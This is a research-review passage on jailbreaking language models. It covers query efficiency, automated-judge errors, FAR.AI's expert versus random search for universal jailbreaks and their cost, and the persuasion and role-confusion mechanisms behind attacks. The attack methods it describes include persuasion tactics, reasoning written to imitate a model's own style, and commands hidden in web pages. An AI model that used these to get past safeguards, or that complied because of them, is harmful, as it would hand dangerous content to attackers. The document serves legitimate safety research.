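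Partial answers raise the limit on how much a searcher can learn from each reply. If 60 per cent of a system's replies are a stock refusal, 25 per cent are refusals that give a reason, 14 per cent are partial answers and 1 per cent are full answers, the kind of reply carries up to 1.4 bits. If the operator replaces everything except the full answers with the same stock refusal, the figure drops to 0.08 bits. Uniform refusals therefore hinder a searcher, but they also prevent ordinary users, such as the supermarket customer asking about wine, from learning why the assistant refused.

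The 1.4 bits are an upper limit because some of the variation is random. A searcher may also fail to use all of the remaining information. Tensor Trust players, for example, learned little from near-misses.

*Bits Leaked per Query* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2025) tested automated attacks on seven models, varying how much of each model's output the attacker could see. Attacks that saw only the answer needed about 1,000 queries. Those that also saw the model's scores for possible next words needed about 100, and those that saw the full reasoning text a model writes before its answer needed a few dozen. Adaptive attacks needed about half as many queries when the information per query doubled, but static attacks showed no such pattern.

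Kaneko and Baldwin also give a formula for the minimum number of queries:

N ≥ log₂(1/ε) / I,

where ε is the chance of error that the searcher will accept and I is the information per query about whatever the searcher wants to find out. It can't be right in general. If a reply completely settles a question with two equally likely answers, it carries 1 bit and one query is enough, but for an error of 1 per cent the formula demands seven. A weaker statement does hold. N queries can't supply more than N × I bits, so picking out one of K equally likely possibilities with few errors takes roughly log₂(K)/I queries or more.

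The measured query counts don't depend on the formula, but the jailbreak counts relied on a content-moderation program that judged whether a reply was harmful, not whether it answered the request. Part of the link between information and queries is also automatic, because when successes become more common, a searcher needs fewer queries and a yes-or-no reply carries more information, even if the searcher learns nothing from it.

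The 1-bit limit applies when either the reply or what the searcher wants to know has only two possible values. A long reply about something with many possible values can reveal more. *Spore* (2026), a study of attacks that extract private information from language models, estimates nearly 1.5 bits per query for its method on GPT-5.4. The estimate uses Kaneko and Baldwin's formula, so it is rough at best.

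### Spending fewer queries

A search can use fewer queries if a language model proposes and updates the prompts. PAIR, a method from 2023, had one model read the target's replies and revise its prompt, much as a person would. Nasr and colleagues used a later model in a similar way. In the scenarios where it succeeded, the median number of queries before its first success ranged from 13 to 110, depending on the target and the defence. They note that an older method, which uses calculations from inside a model to search for an effective string of characters, takes about 256,000 queries to produce one short string.

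A searcher can also keep a record of earlier attacks and use it for new ones, as JailExpert, a method from 2025, does. Jailbreakers who share prompts on Discord build such a record together.

The third way is transfer, which means finding an attack on one model and then trying it on another. Most of the trial and error happens on the first model, and the target receives only the best candidates. How many queries this saves depends on what the two models have in common. *AI Security Leaderboard* found that some jailbreak components raised success rates on both of its weaker models and for every kind of request, while others helped only in some cases.

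Known techniques can also make plain repetition more efficient. When Hughes and colleagues added a jailbreak technique that someone else had already published to their random alterations, the number of tries needed for a 74 per cent success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 6,000 to 274. This is a 22-fold reduction, although they report it as 28-fold, and almost all of it came from the published technique.

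These figures count only queries to the target. They leave out the computation needed to run a model that revises prompts and the queries used to build a record of past attacks. Queries to the target matter most to an attacker who can send only a limited number of messages, but one who pays for computing time may spend less on a crude search that sends many cheap prompts than on a clever one that sends few.

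### When the judge is wrong

All of this assumes that the searcher can recognise a success. FAR.AI, the research organisation behind *AI Security Leaderboard*, measured how often its automated judge made mistakes. The judge rated each reply for compliance, relevance and how much of the expected harmful content it contained, and flagged a success only if all three ratings were high enough. Members of FAR.AI's red team labelled 600 replies by hand. Reviewers who saw neither verdict then relabelled the 84 replies on which the judge and the first labeller had disagreed.

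By the final labels, the judge flagged 2.3 per cent of the failures as successes (false positives) and missed 23.6 per cent of the true successes (false negatives). An error rate of 2.3 per cent sounds low, but its effect depends on how rare true successes are. Suppose the judge reads 100,000 replies:

| True successes | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
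| 1 in 10 | 7,640 | 2,070 | 21% |
| 1 in 100 | 764 | 2,277 | 75% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 76 | 2,298 | 97% |

If one try in 1,000 truly succeeds, about 30 of every 31 flags are false. A program that stops at its first flag will stop after about 42 tries on average, nearly always on a false one. This happened to Hughes and colleagues on a smaller scale. People checked every reply their judge flagged and rejected some, but the search on those requests had already ended. As a result, the success rates for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 seemed to level off, though they may not have reached a real limit.

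The judge is still useful if a person reads the replies it flags. In the last row of the table, that person reads about 31 replies for each success, compared with about 1,000 without the judge. This makes sense provided the person knows enough about the subject to tell whether a fluent answer is correct. FAR.AI's labellers were not subject experts and did not check whether the answers were accurate.

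The judge's error rate also varied by model. It wrongly flagged as successes 4.6 per cent of failures from Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3.0 per cent from Grok 4.3, 2.0 per cent (two replies) from GPT-5.5 and none from Claude Opus 4.7. The samples were small, with between 67 and 100 failures per model, so some of these differences may be due to chance. More importantly, the final labels contained no true successes for GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.7, so this sample cannot be used to estimate how often the judge would miss one on either model. The judge is therefore hardest to check on the best-defended models, where its accuracy matters most.

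How FAR.AI chose the replies also affects the rates. For the two weaker models, it picked about half the replies because the judge had flagged them. If flags are rarer in normal use, the sample overstates the false positives and understates the misses. FAR.AI avoided this problem for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 by choosing replies at random, and the judge wrongly flagged 2 of those 200. At that rate, if one reply in 1,000 were a true success, about 93 per cent of flags would still be false.

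When the searcher needs only one success, misses do less damage than false flags. A judge that misses 23.6 per cent of successes makes the search about 31 per cent longer. Misses do more damage than false flags when the goal is a universal jailbreak, which FAR.AI defines as one that works on at least 75 per cent of the requests in a domain. Scattered false flags will almost never add up to 75 per cent. But if the judge missed 23.6 per cent of successes on every method, one that worked on 90 per cent of requests would score about 69 per cent and fail the test, and one that worked on every request would score only 76 per cent.

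## One expert's choices against random combinations

Intuition can shorten a search by raising the chance that each try works. In June and July 2026, FAR.AI ran an experiment that comes close to measuring this effect. FAR.AI made 1,000 attacks by randomly combining jailbreak components from a fixed set, and had one experienced red-teamer choose combinations from the same set for another 500. It tried all 1,500 on four leading models: Grok 4.5 from xAI, Gemini 3.1 Pro from Google, Claude Fable 5 from Anthropic and GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI.

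### How the test worked

The team gathered 67 components from research papers, code repositories and online forums, and added a few of its own. It rewrote most of them because developers often block the exact wording of well-known prompts. Twenty-three of the components are carriers, which contain the forbidden request. The rest are optional: 21 add something to the prompt, 17 transform its text or turn it into another medium, and 6 are fixed messages to send after the first reply. A candidate combines one carrier, any number of additions, and at most one transformation. The 21 additions alone allow about 2.1 million selections (2²¹), and the whole set allows more than 100 million valid candidates.

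Both the random candidates and the red-teamer's were spread about evenly across the 23 carriers, so the red-teamer couldn't concentrate on the best carriers and had to show judgement in choosing the optional parts. According to *AI Security Leaderboard*, the red-teamer specified the 500 candidates by hand, consistently including components with a good track record and leaving out those that seemed unlikely to help. The list wasn't tailored to any one model or subject.

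Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, gives a slightly different account in *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast. He says the team asked the expert which methods were most likely to succeed and made those more likely to appear in the combinations. On his account, the expert supplied a set of weights that would fit on one page. If the red-teamer instead wrote out every combination, the list may also reflect a sense of which components work well together, which is harder to write down.

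The test used 360 forbidden requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half asked for specific technical content that is harmful in itself, and outside specialists reviewed these. The other half stated a harmful purpose more openly. FAR.AI first sent each request ten times without a jailbreak. Grok answered 15 of the 360 at least once, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol each answered one, and Claude Fable 5 answered none.

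A candidate met FAR.AI's 75 per cent threshold for a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 54 of a domain's 72 requests. Trying every candidate on every request and model would have taken 2.16 million attempts, so FAR.AI screened them in three stages. It first tested each candidate on eight requests per domain and kept it for that domain if it worked on at least four. It then tested the remaining candidates on 24 different requests, and those that worked on half went on to be tested on all 72.

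The first stage took 240,000 attempts and filtered candidates well. A candidate that works on exactly 75 per cent of requests has about a 97 per cent chance of passing, while one that works on 20 per cent has about a 6 per cent chance. The automated judge misses some true successes, so the final counts are probably too low.

### What the two searches found

The table counts a candidate once if it was universal in at least one domain.

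| Model | Random (1,000) | Expert (500) | Random candidates per success | Expert candidates per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) | 16 | 1.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) | 56 | 2.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | – | – |

The red-teamer's candidates were about 12 times as likely as random ones to be universal on Grok, and about 26 times as likely on Gemini. FAR.AI puts the gain at roughly an order of magnitude, but it compares raw counts without adjusting for the red-teamer having half as many candidates. The Gemini ratio is imprecise because only 18 random candidates succeeded. The true average could be anywhere from about 35 to 88 random candidates per success.

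The 75 per cent threshold also makes the difference look larger than a count of individual answers would. Suppose random candidates work on 40 per cent of requests on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. If their success rates follow a bell curve, about 4 per cent of them reach the threshold. If the average rises to 65 per cent with the same spread, about 31 per cent do. An increase of less than two-thirds in the average therefore makes universal jailbreaks nearly eight times as common. The red-teamer may have needed to improve each candidate only moderately to produce such a large increase.

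Finding no universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random draws against Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't show that none exist. If about 0.3 per cent of all random candidates were universal, there would still be a 5 per cent chance of finding none in 1,000 draws. The result therefore rules out only higher rates with 95 per cent confidence, and about 300,000 of the 100 million candidates could still be universal.

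The red-teamer's 500 failed candidates could lower this limit. By the same calculation, they rule out a success rate above about 0.6 per cent for candidates chosen this way. If the red-teamer was at least 12 times as good as chance on these models too, the random rate would have to be below about 0.05 per cent. Nobody knows whether the red-teamer had that advantage here, because neither search produced a success to compare.

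The two zeros may also have come from different defences. When FAR.AI sent the plain requests, Anthropic's system blocked every one before Claude Fable 5 wrote anything. OpenAI's system blocked most biological and cyber requests in the same way, but at most about a fifth of those in the other domains, where most refusals must have come from GPT-5.6 Sol itself.

Neither search found a universal jailbreak for biology on Grok 4.5 either, although the red-teamer's candidates had included ten for the previous version, Grok 4.3. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 was about as vulnerable as before or more so. A developer's update can evidently make part of an expert's knowledge useless while the rest still works.

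### What a random jailbreak costs

FAR.AI reports that random search cost an average of about $58 per universal jailbreak on Grok and $278 on Gemini. It divided its spending on each model by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. These averages imply total spending of roughly $3,700 on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini, or about $4 and $5 per candidate.

The average price of a Grok jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain is $58. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, says that $58 was enough for an attack that worked on Grok across every domain, which can't be right because no candidate was universal in biology.

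An average says little about someone who wants just one jailbreak and stops on finding it, so FAR.AI also modelled such an attacker. This attacker tries each candidate on eight requests, drops it if fewer than half work, and otherwise tests it on 103 in total. With 103 requests, the attacker can usually tell a candidate that works 85 per cent of the time from one that works 75 per cent of the time. The estimated cost is a product:

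cost = price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates per success × correction for near-duplicates.

The correction raises the cost when the successful candidates share many components, because a searcher who misses the shared idea misses all of them.

In the domains where FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks, the modelled cost was $102 to $206 on Grok and $307 to $581 on Gemini. Cyber had the highest modelled cost of these domains on Grok, at $206, but according to the announcement it cost $24 and was Grok's weakest domain. The order of the domains changes with the method, but Grok is cheaper to jailbreak than Gemini under both.

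An attacker who skipped the quick screen would pay about 5 to 11 times as much. Even a one-request screen would cut the median cost on Grok from $925 to $129. This saving is about as large as the red-teamer's advantage, and anyone can get it by trying a candidate once or a few times before testing it thoroughly.

For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, FAR.AI says it is 95 per cent confident that an attacker would have to spend at least $14,200. That claim is too strong, because the calculation puts a lower bound on the average cost, and a lucky attacker could pay much less. If 0.3 per cent of candidates were universal, an attacker would have a 26 per cent chance of finding one in the first 100. FAR.AI also gives $14,200 for Grok's and Gemini's biology results, although its formula uses the price of each model's own queries. The figure therefore looks more like a common cut-off than a separate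 estimate for each model.

All these costs assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are more useful for comparing models than for estimating what an attack would really cost. Other organisations want a similar measure. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes a draft scheme from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, that rates a jailbreak's "ease of discovery" from 0 to 3.

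An expert's intuition is most valuable where successes are rare. An attacker with the toolkit who wants one jailbreak for Gemini can't save more than about $278 on average by hiring an expert, which wouldn't buy much of a professional's time. But if one random candidate in 100,000 worked and each cost $5 to test, random search would cost $500,000 on average, and a 26-fold advantage would reduce that to less than $20,000. The experiment provides no evidence, however, that the red-teamer's intuition worked where successes were rare.

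### Intuition as a prior

In statistics, a prior is the set of probabilities a person gives to different possibilities before seeing new evidence. The red-teamer's sense of what works can be treated as a prior over the 100 million candidates. The chance that the next candidate is universal is

P(success) = Σ q(v) × u(v),

where the sum covers every candidate v, q(v) is the chance that the searcher picks v, and u(v) is 1 if v is universal on the target and 0 if it isn't. The components and the target determine u, so intuition can change only q. Random search spreads q widely, while the red-teamer concentrated it on a small part of the space where more of the candidates work. If no candidate works, as may be true of biology on Grok 4.5, changing q makes no difference.

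A searcher who could discard half the candidates without losing any that work would double the success rate, a gain of one bit. A 12-fold gain is 3.6 bits, and a 26-fold gain is 4.7. In the best case, the red-teamer's advantage on these two models amounts to knowing the answers to four or five yes-or-no questions, such as whether to include a certain component. Real components only shift the odds, so it would take more than five facts about them, but still few enough to write down.

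FAR.AI's analysis of the components supports this view. Using only the random candidates, the team measured each component's effect as the success rate of candidates with it minus the success rate of those without it. The five components that the red-teamer used much more often than chance all had a positive effect. Five others, which appeared in the random candidates but never in the red-teamer's, had a negligible or negative effect.

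So a program could have learned much of what the red-teamer knew by testing 1,000 random candidates, for a few thousand dollars per model. Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that his team's intuition for what works came from a lot of trial and error in earlier testing, so people had also learned it from results, but without recording them systematically. He added that many of the most effective techniques "aren't technical at all". The red-teamer may therefore have needed little theory of how language models work, but a list of components and their measured effects would still be technical knowledge, because anyone could read and use it.

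FAR.AI didn't build a third set of 500 candidates from the measured effects alone to compare with the red-teamer's, though that would be the obvious next step. Kahneman and Klein's review of formulas and professionals suggests that a formula based on those effects would do well, because the task has a clear criterion and many similar cases. It would be less reliable for the transformations. A candidate can contain only one of the 17, so each appears on average in fewer than 60 of the 1,000 random candidates, too few to measure a small effect accurately.

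A list of separate effects would also miss how components work together, since a component that is useful alone can be redundant beside another. When the interviewer asked what experts add, Gleave said that much of it is common sense, such as combining different kinds of strategy instead of using two components that do the same job. A program could measure pairs too, but larger combinations quickly become too numerous to test, and a person's judgement is hardest to replace there.

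A more basic problem with measurement on a well-defended model is that if every candidate fails, every component has a measured effect of zero. The searcher then has to get a prior elsewhere, such as from results on weaker models, partial answers or experience. Since some components help only on certain models or in certain domains, that prior would be partly wrong, and the searcher couldn't tell which part.

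FAR.AI also ranked the ten model-domain pairs for Grok and Gemini by average success rate, once for the random candidates and once for the red-teamer's. The rankings were nearly the same, with a Spearman correlation of 0.93, where 1 means an identical order. FAR.AI concludes that the red-teamer attacked the same weak points more effectively and didn't find different kinds of weakness.

The correlation supports only part of that conclusion. It shows that both searches did better in the same domains, as we would expect if some domains have weaker safeguards. Two searches could produce identical domain rankings and still get past the safeguards in different ways. Because both used the same 67 components, the red-teamer also had little room to find anything completely new.

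The red-teamer's jailbreaks were more likely to work in three or more domains, while most of the random ones were universal in just one. Gleave attributes this to a human "taste" for general patterns, whereas programs keep improving an attack in one narrow area. But the random search didn't improve its attacks, so the experiment didn't compare the red-teamer with that kind of program. A simpler explanation is that stronger jailbreaks reach 75 per cent in more domains.

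### One person and a ready-made toolkit

All 500 expert candidates came from one red-teamer, so the experiment can't show how much experts differ. It also included no novice, so it can't show whether someone with an hour's instruction in avoiding duplication would have gained much of the same advantage or very little of it. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* draws on many people's ideas because it uses attacks from public competitions. In its November 2026 results, a single attempt got past the safeguards against chemical misuse 1.4 per cent of the time on GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 per cent on Gemini 4 Neon. These per-attempt rates don't measure universal jailbreaks, but they show that crowdsourced attacks still sometimes succeed on newer models.

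Both searches used a toolkit of 67 components that people had already found, adapted and judged promising, so even the random search started with a great deal of human knowledge. A program that combined random words would almost certainly have found nothing. The experiment measures what an expert adds to a good collection of components. It leaves out the skill of inventing or rewording them, which many of the people Inie and colleagues interviewed considered the core of the work. The red-teamer also belonged to the organisation that had assembled the toolkit and run earlier tests, so some of the apparent intuition may have been memory of how these components had performed.

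The red-teamer's candidates also resembled one another, so the count of 385 successes overstates their variety. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), the press release, combines the results of the two searches and counts 448 "distinct" universal jailbreaks on Grok and 249 on Gemini. The combinations are distinct, but FAR.AI adjusted only its modelled costs for near-duplicates, not these counts.

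The red-teamer used the carriers evenly, so the successes can't all be variations on one way of making the request. Each of the 23 carriers appeared in 21 or 22 candidates, which means the 385 successes on Grok must involve at least 18 carriers and the 231 on Gemini at least 11. But many of the successes may depend on the same few optional components. If so, a developer who learned to block those components could stop hundreds of the jailbreaks at once.

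Finally, every attack was static. Some candidates included a follow-up message, but its text was fixed in advance. The experiment therefore cleanly measures how well someone can choose before seeing any reply, but not how well they can learn from replies, which the professional testers in Li and colleagues' study did constantly. FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks because running a separate search for each request would have cost too much.

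Adaptive attacks can succeed where these static ones didn't. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) used an attacking model that rewrote its prompts in response to refusals. Its best method succeeded on 5.0 per cent of requests to Claude Fable 5, counting only successes that at least four of five AI judges confirmed. The successful attacks usually needed one or two revisions. The success rate is far below the 75 per cent that a universal jailbreak requires, so it doesn't contradict FAR.AI's result of zero, but it shows that the model sometimes gives harmful answers.

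Static tests may also rank models differently from tests in conversation. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that Cisco researchers compared 15 models. Single prompts succeeded about 18 per cent of the time on Gemini 3 Pro, while attacks over several turns succeeded 73 per cent. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite did relatively badly against single prompts but had the lowest multi-turn success rate of the group, at about 8 per cent. Similarly, the tester who chooses the best fixed combinations may not be the one who does best once the model starts replying.

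## Whether practitioners' explanations are right

A red-teamer can choose components that work without knowing why they work. Most practitioners have an explanation, such as that they flattered, out-argued or distracted the model, and it guides their next prompt. Such an explanation can be wrong and still lead to prompts that succeed. Similarly, people once drained marshes to remove the bad air they blamed for malaria, and malaria declined because draining the marshes also removed the mosquitoes that carry it.

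### Two ways safety training can fail

The best-known explanation of jailbreaks comes from Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*. They point out that chat models are trained to continue text, follow instructions and refuse certain requests, and that these aims can conflict, a failure mode they call competing objectives. An attacker can write a prompt in which a refusal would break a harmless-looking instruction or be a very unlikely continuation of the text.

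*Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?* calls the other failure mode mismatched generalisation. Safety training uses much less varied text than the rest of training, so a model can understand a harmful request written in a form, such as encoded text, that its safety training didn't cover.

The two ideas lead to different predictions. If objectives compete, an attack should stop working once its instructions no longer conflict with refusing, even if the rest of the prompt stays the same. If safety training has gaps, an attack that uses an unusual kind of input should work only on models capable enough to understand it.

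Wei and colleagues tested both predictions on 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's red-teaming. One attack gave GPT-4 rules that excluded the usual wording of a refusal. It succeeded on eight requests, but on none when the rules were reversed. Another attack dictated a cheerful opening for the reply and succeeded on seven requests, compared with two for a neutral opening, a difference that could be due to chance.

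Encoded requests succeeded 11 times on GPT-4 but once on the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, which mostly failed to understand them. Role-play attacks worked much better on GPT-3.5 Turbo. So a more capable model can be safer against one kind of attack and more vulnerable to another.

Wei and colleagues also used their explanation to design new attacks. The strongest, which combined several techniques, succeeded on 93 per cent of 317 further requests with GPT-4 and 87 per cent with Claude v1.3. The explanation is therefore useful, but a theory can suggest good attacks without being true, as with the marshes. They acknowledge that they had only "indirect confirmation", because they couldn't examine either company's models from the inside.

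Their account can also be made to fit almost any jailbreak after the fact. If a fictional setting works, it may have set helpfulness against safety, or it may have been a kind of input that safety training didn't cover. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) claims to validate mismatched generalisation by combining attacks that a model resists one at a time. But the combined attacks in *Jailbroken* drew on both failure modes, so a combination's success doesn't establish either one as the cause. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) treats the account as a prominent hypothesis but describes the reasons for these failures as "insufficiently understood".

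### Taking a jailbreak apart

A more direct way to check an explanation is to remove the part of a prompt that supposedly makes it succeed. Yu and colleagues did this before their experiment with novices and experts. They started with the jailbreak that worked best across GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM-2 out of the 448 they had collected. It combined a description of a fictional AI without morals, a statement that this AI never refuses, and a request for detailed answers. They changed one component at a time and tested each version on requests for misinformation.

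Changing the characters' names had the least effect, and the name of the fictional AI made hardly any difference. Removing either the description of the AI's character or the statements about never refusing cut the success rate (the share of replies that weren't outright refusals) almost by half. Removing the request for detail mainly made the answers less detailed.

The experts in the later experiment often copied the names of fictional AI characters along with the rest of the prompt. If this result holds for other prompts, the names had no effect, but the experts had no reason to notice because the prompts worked.

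The importance of the statements about never refusing fits Wei and colleagues' idea of competing objectives. But Yu and colleagues tested the components of only one prompt, and jailbreaks in their collection succeeded most often on requests for misinformation. Removing one component at a time also can't show how the components work together.

Another common belief is that longer prompts work better. In the same collection, length did correlate with success, but the correlation was 0.21, so length accounts for only about 4 per cent of the variation in success. Even that link may not be causal, because the types of jailbreak differed greatly in length. Prompts that simulated another AI averaged 434 tokens, while those that merely disguised the user's purpose averaged 47. In the prompt that the researchers took apart, a short statement about never refusing kept more of the effect than no statement,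 so the effect depended partly on content.

Hughes and colleagues used a program that altered requests at random until one got through, then looked for patterns by comparing the alterations that worked with those that didn't. They found no significant relationship between the alterations and the content of the requests. They also gave models lists of successful and failed versions and asked them to describe each list. The models identified no difference, even when the attacks had been aimed at them. Testers should therefore not put much trust in a model's explanation of why a jailbreak worked.

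Asking models for descriptions is a fairly weak way to look for a pattern, and scrambled letters are very different from a person's deliberate rewording. Still, the result is a reason to be careful about explaining a single success. On a second try, a successful text prompt worked 46 per cent of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 15 per cent on Gemini 1.5 Pro. When the researchers minimised the randomness of the replies, successful prompts tended either to keep working or to keep failing, which suggests that some had a real effect and others had succeeded by chance.

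### Whether models give in to persuasion

Many practitioners treat a model like a person who responds to social pressure. In *Call Me A Jerk*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) tested this on GPT-4o mini. They wrote prompts using each of the seven principles of persuasion described by the psychologist Robert Cialdini, a member of the team, and control prompts of similar length and tone without the principle. Each prompt asked the model either to insult the user or to explain how to make lidocaine, a local anaesthetic. They ran each of the 28 prompts 1,000 times and had another model judge the replies. Compliance averaged 33.3 per cent with the control prompts and 72.0 per cent with the persuasive ones.

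*Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) then tested Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all of which reasoned before answering. In 126,000 conversations about making six regulated substances, persuasion raised compliance from 35.3 to 51.3 per cent. The table gives compliance with and without each principle.

| Principle | Insult, 2025 | Lidocaine, 2025 | Six substances, 2026 |
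|---|---|---|---|
| Authority (an expert is behind the request) | 32% → 72% | 5% → 95% | 25% → 35% |
| Commitment (a milder request comes first) | 19% → 100% | 1% → 100% | 47% → 83% |
| Liking (praise) | 28% → 50% | 100% → 100% | 19% → 26% |
| Reciprocity (a favour comes first) | 12% → 23% | 85% → 92% | 24% → 31% |
| Scarcity (time is short) | 13% → 85% | 48% → 77% | 54% → 63% |
| Social proof (others do it) | 90% → 96% | 1% → 18% | 57% → 76% |
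| Unity (a shared identity) | 2% → 47% | 30% → 54% | 23% → 45% |

In 2025, persuasion raised compliance in 13 of the 14 pairs of prompts. If persuasion had no effect, the chance of seeing that many increases would be less than 1 in 1,000. In 2026, all seven persuasion principles raised average compliance on all three models. Practitioners can therefore expect these tactics to help with similar requests.

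The seven lidocaine control prompts all asked for the same information without using the persuasion principle being tested, yet compliance ranged from 1 to 100 per cent. Incidental differences in wording and context affected compliance more than persuasion did on average. Running a prompt 1,000 times measures compliance with that prompt accurately, but doesn't show how well other ways of flattering a model or appealing to authority would work. Meincke and colleagues warn against ranking the principles for this reason.

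Commitment had the largest effect in 2026. In that test, the model had answered a milder request earlier in the conversation, while the control conversation had no earlier answer. A simpler possible explanation than a wish to be consistent is that a helpful answer already in the conversation makes another one more likely, just as werewolves already in a story kept coming back for one of the hobbyists.

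The 2026 researchers say they don't know exactly why persuasion works. They think models probably learned the pattern from human writing, in which people often defer to experts and return favours, and from training that rewarded polite and cooperative replies. Some models identified the tactic in their reasoning, and one wrote that the user was trying to butter it up. The researchers conclude that the weakness is "sociological, not technical", but their explanation is about training data, which is technical. A psychologist and an engineer could both predict that persuasion would work, for different reasons.

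The closest thing to a failed replication is the team's own pilot with GPT-4o, a larger model than the one in the 2025 experiment. Persuasion raised compliance in only half of the cases, because in the others the model already complied or refused nearly every time. For the 2026 experiment, the team deliberately chose substances for which the models refused requests only some of the time. The 16-point increase therefore applies to borderline requests, and persuasion may have much less effect on requests that a model always refuses.

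### What open models reveal

Researchers can examine a model's internal workings if its developer publishes the weights. The model turns a prompt into long lists of numbers, called representations, and a simple program can learn to read information from them. Kirch and colleagues, in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2024), trained such programs to tell successful jailbreak prompts from failed ones, using 10,800 attempts that covered 35 methods. The programs did this well, but they often did poorly on methods left out of their training.

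A detector trained on some jailbreak methods did not reliably recognise others, which suggests that different methods depend on different features of the prompt. Some of these features were non-linear, so a detector couldn't find them just by adding up separate signals. These findings count against any single explanation of jailbreaks, including a practitioner's belief that the trick is always to distract the model or always to win its trust.

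Models nevertheless share weaknesses. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) studied when a jailbreak for one model also works on another. They applied 33 jailbreak methods to 313 harmful requests and sent each resulting prompt to 20 open models, ten times per model. They measured a jailbreak's strength on the first model by the average score of the ten replies, and counted it as a success on the second if that model's best reply scored at least half the maximum.

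To compare two models, the researchers gave both 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they listed the 100 others that each model represented most similarly, then measured how much the two lists overlapped. A jailbreak's strength on one model was always a reasonably good guide to its success on the other when the overlap was high, but only sometimes a good guide when it was low.

Angell and colleagues conclude that mismatched generalisation, the failure of safety training to cover unfamiliar inputs, doesn't fully explain why jailbreaks work. They blame a deeper flaw in how models represent text. The correlation alone doesn't establish this, because models from the same family probably have similar safety training as well as similar representations. The researchers' other experiment is better evidence. They trained one model to imitate another's answers to harmless prompts, and jailbreaks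 then transferred better between the two, although the training included none of the second model's responses to harmful requests.

A tester who says "this works on everything" may therefore have tried it only on models that resemble one another. The tester may also have used only easy requests. Hughes and colleagues ranked requests by how many tries each one took and found a similar order for most models, with correlations typically between 0.6 and 0.8. Someone who tests a favourite prompt on the same few easy requests will see it succeed on one model after another and may give the prompt too much credit. The correlations were lower, between 0.3 and 0.5, for a model with the RR defence, which Li and colleagues' testers also attacked.

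### Sounding like the model itself

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) reports a case where the obvious explanation was wrong. A chat model receives everything as one long text, with hidden tags marking which parts come from the operator, the user, an outside document or the model's own reasoning. The researchers argue that models often judge where a passage comes from by its style instead of its tag, which they call role confusion.

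The researchers tested the idea with made-up reasoning that argued for answering a harmful request and imitated the way the target model reasons. Six OpenAI models answered at most 4 per cent of the 313 requests when the researchers sent them on their own or, according to OpenAI's figures, with standard jailbreaks. With the imitation reasoning, the success rate was between 17 and 52 per cent on the three GPT-5 models and over 80 per cent on the other three. GPT-Red discovered the same general kind of attack during its training.

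This attack worked mostly because of the arguments' style, though someone who discovered it by trial and error would probably think that the argument had convinced the model. When Ye and colleagues replaced plausible arguments with absurd ones, such as a rule that depended on the colour of the user's shirt, the success rate only fell from 63 to 60 per cent. They then kept the arguments but had another model rewrite them without the characteristic style, and the success rate fell from 61 to 10 per cent.

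The researchers also examined the internal representations of four open models. They put identical passages of web text inside different tags and trained a detector to tell from the representations which tag surrounded each passage. Because the passages were identical, the detector could learn only the effect of the tags. Yet when the researchers tagged an entire conversation about gardening as the user's words, the detector still gave the part written as reasoning an 85 per cent probability of being the model's own. The model evidently represented the style and the tag in much the same way.

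The detector's readings also predicted which attacks would work. Among 626 attempts with and without the imitated style, 9 per cent succeeded in the group with the lowest readings and 90 per cent in the group with the highest. In a separate test, the researchers hid a command to steal data in web pages that an AI agent was reading. The success rate rose from 2 to 70 per cent as the model's representation of the command became more like its representation of a user's request.

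Ye and colleagues attribute these successes to role confusion. Their experiments show that style affects both the representation and the outcome, but they didn't alter the representation directly without changing the text, so style might also affect the outcome in some other way. Their explanation is compatible with mismatched generalisation, since they too argue that current defences mostly recognise familiar attacks and miss new ones. It adds that the model can mistake who is speaking, a reason that neither of Wei and colleagues' failure modes includes.

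### When a wrong explanation matters

Suppose a tester had found the imitation attack and believed that good arguments persuade the model. Her prompts would keep working as long as she wrote in the same style. If she rewrote the arguments in clearer prose to improve them, most would fail, and her theory would not explain why. A theory can make good predictions about the prompts a person usually writes and still be wrong about the cause, and the error shows up only when she changes something she thought was unimportant.

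Testing a different model can also expose a wrong explanation. Claude v1.3 refused every role-play attack that Wei and colleagues tried, and even refused a harmless request in the same format, probably because Anthropic had trained it against role play. For each of the 32 requests, at least one of the other attacks worked. But a tester who had learned on GPT-4 that models can't resist a well-written character might have concluded from the role-play refusals that Claude couldn't be jailbroken.

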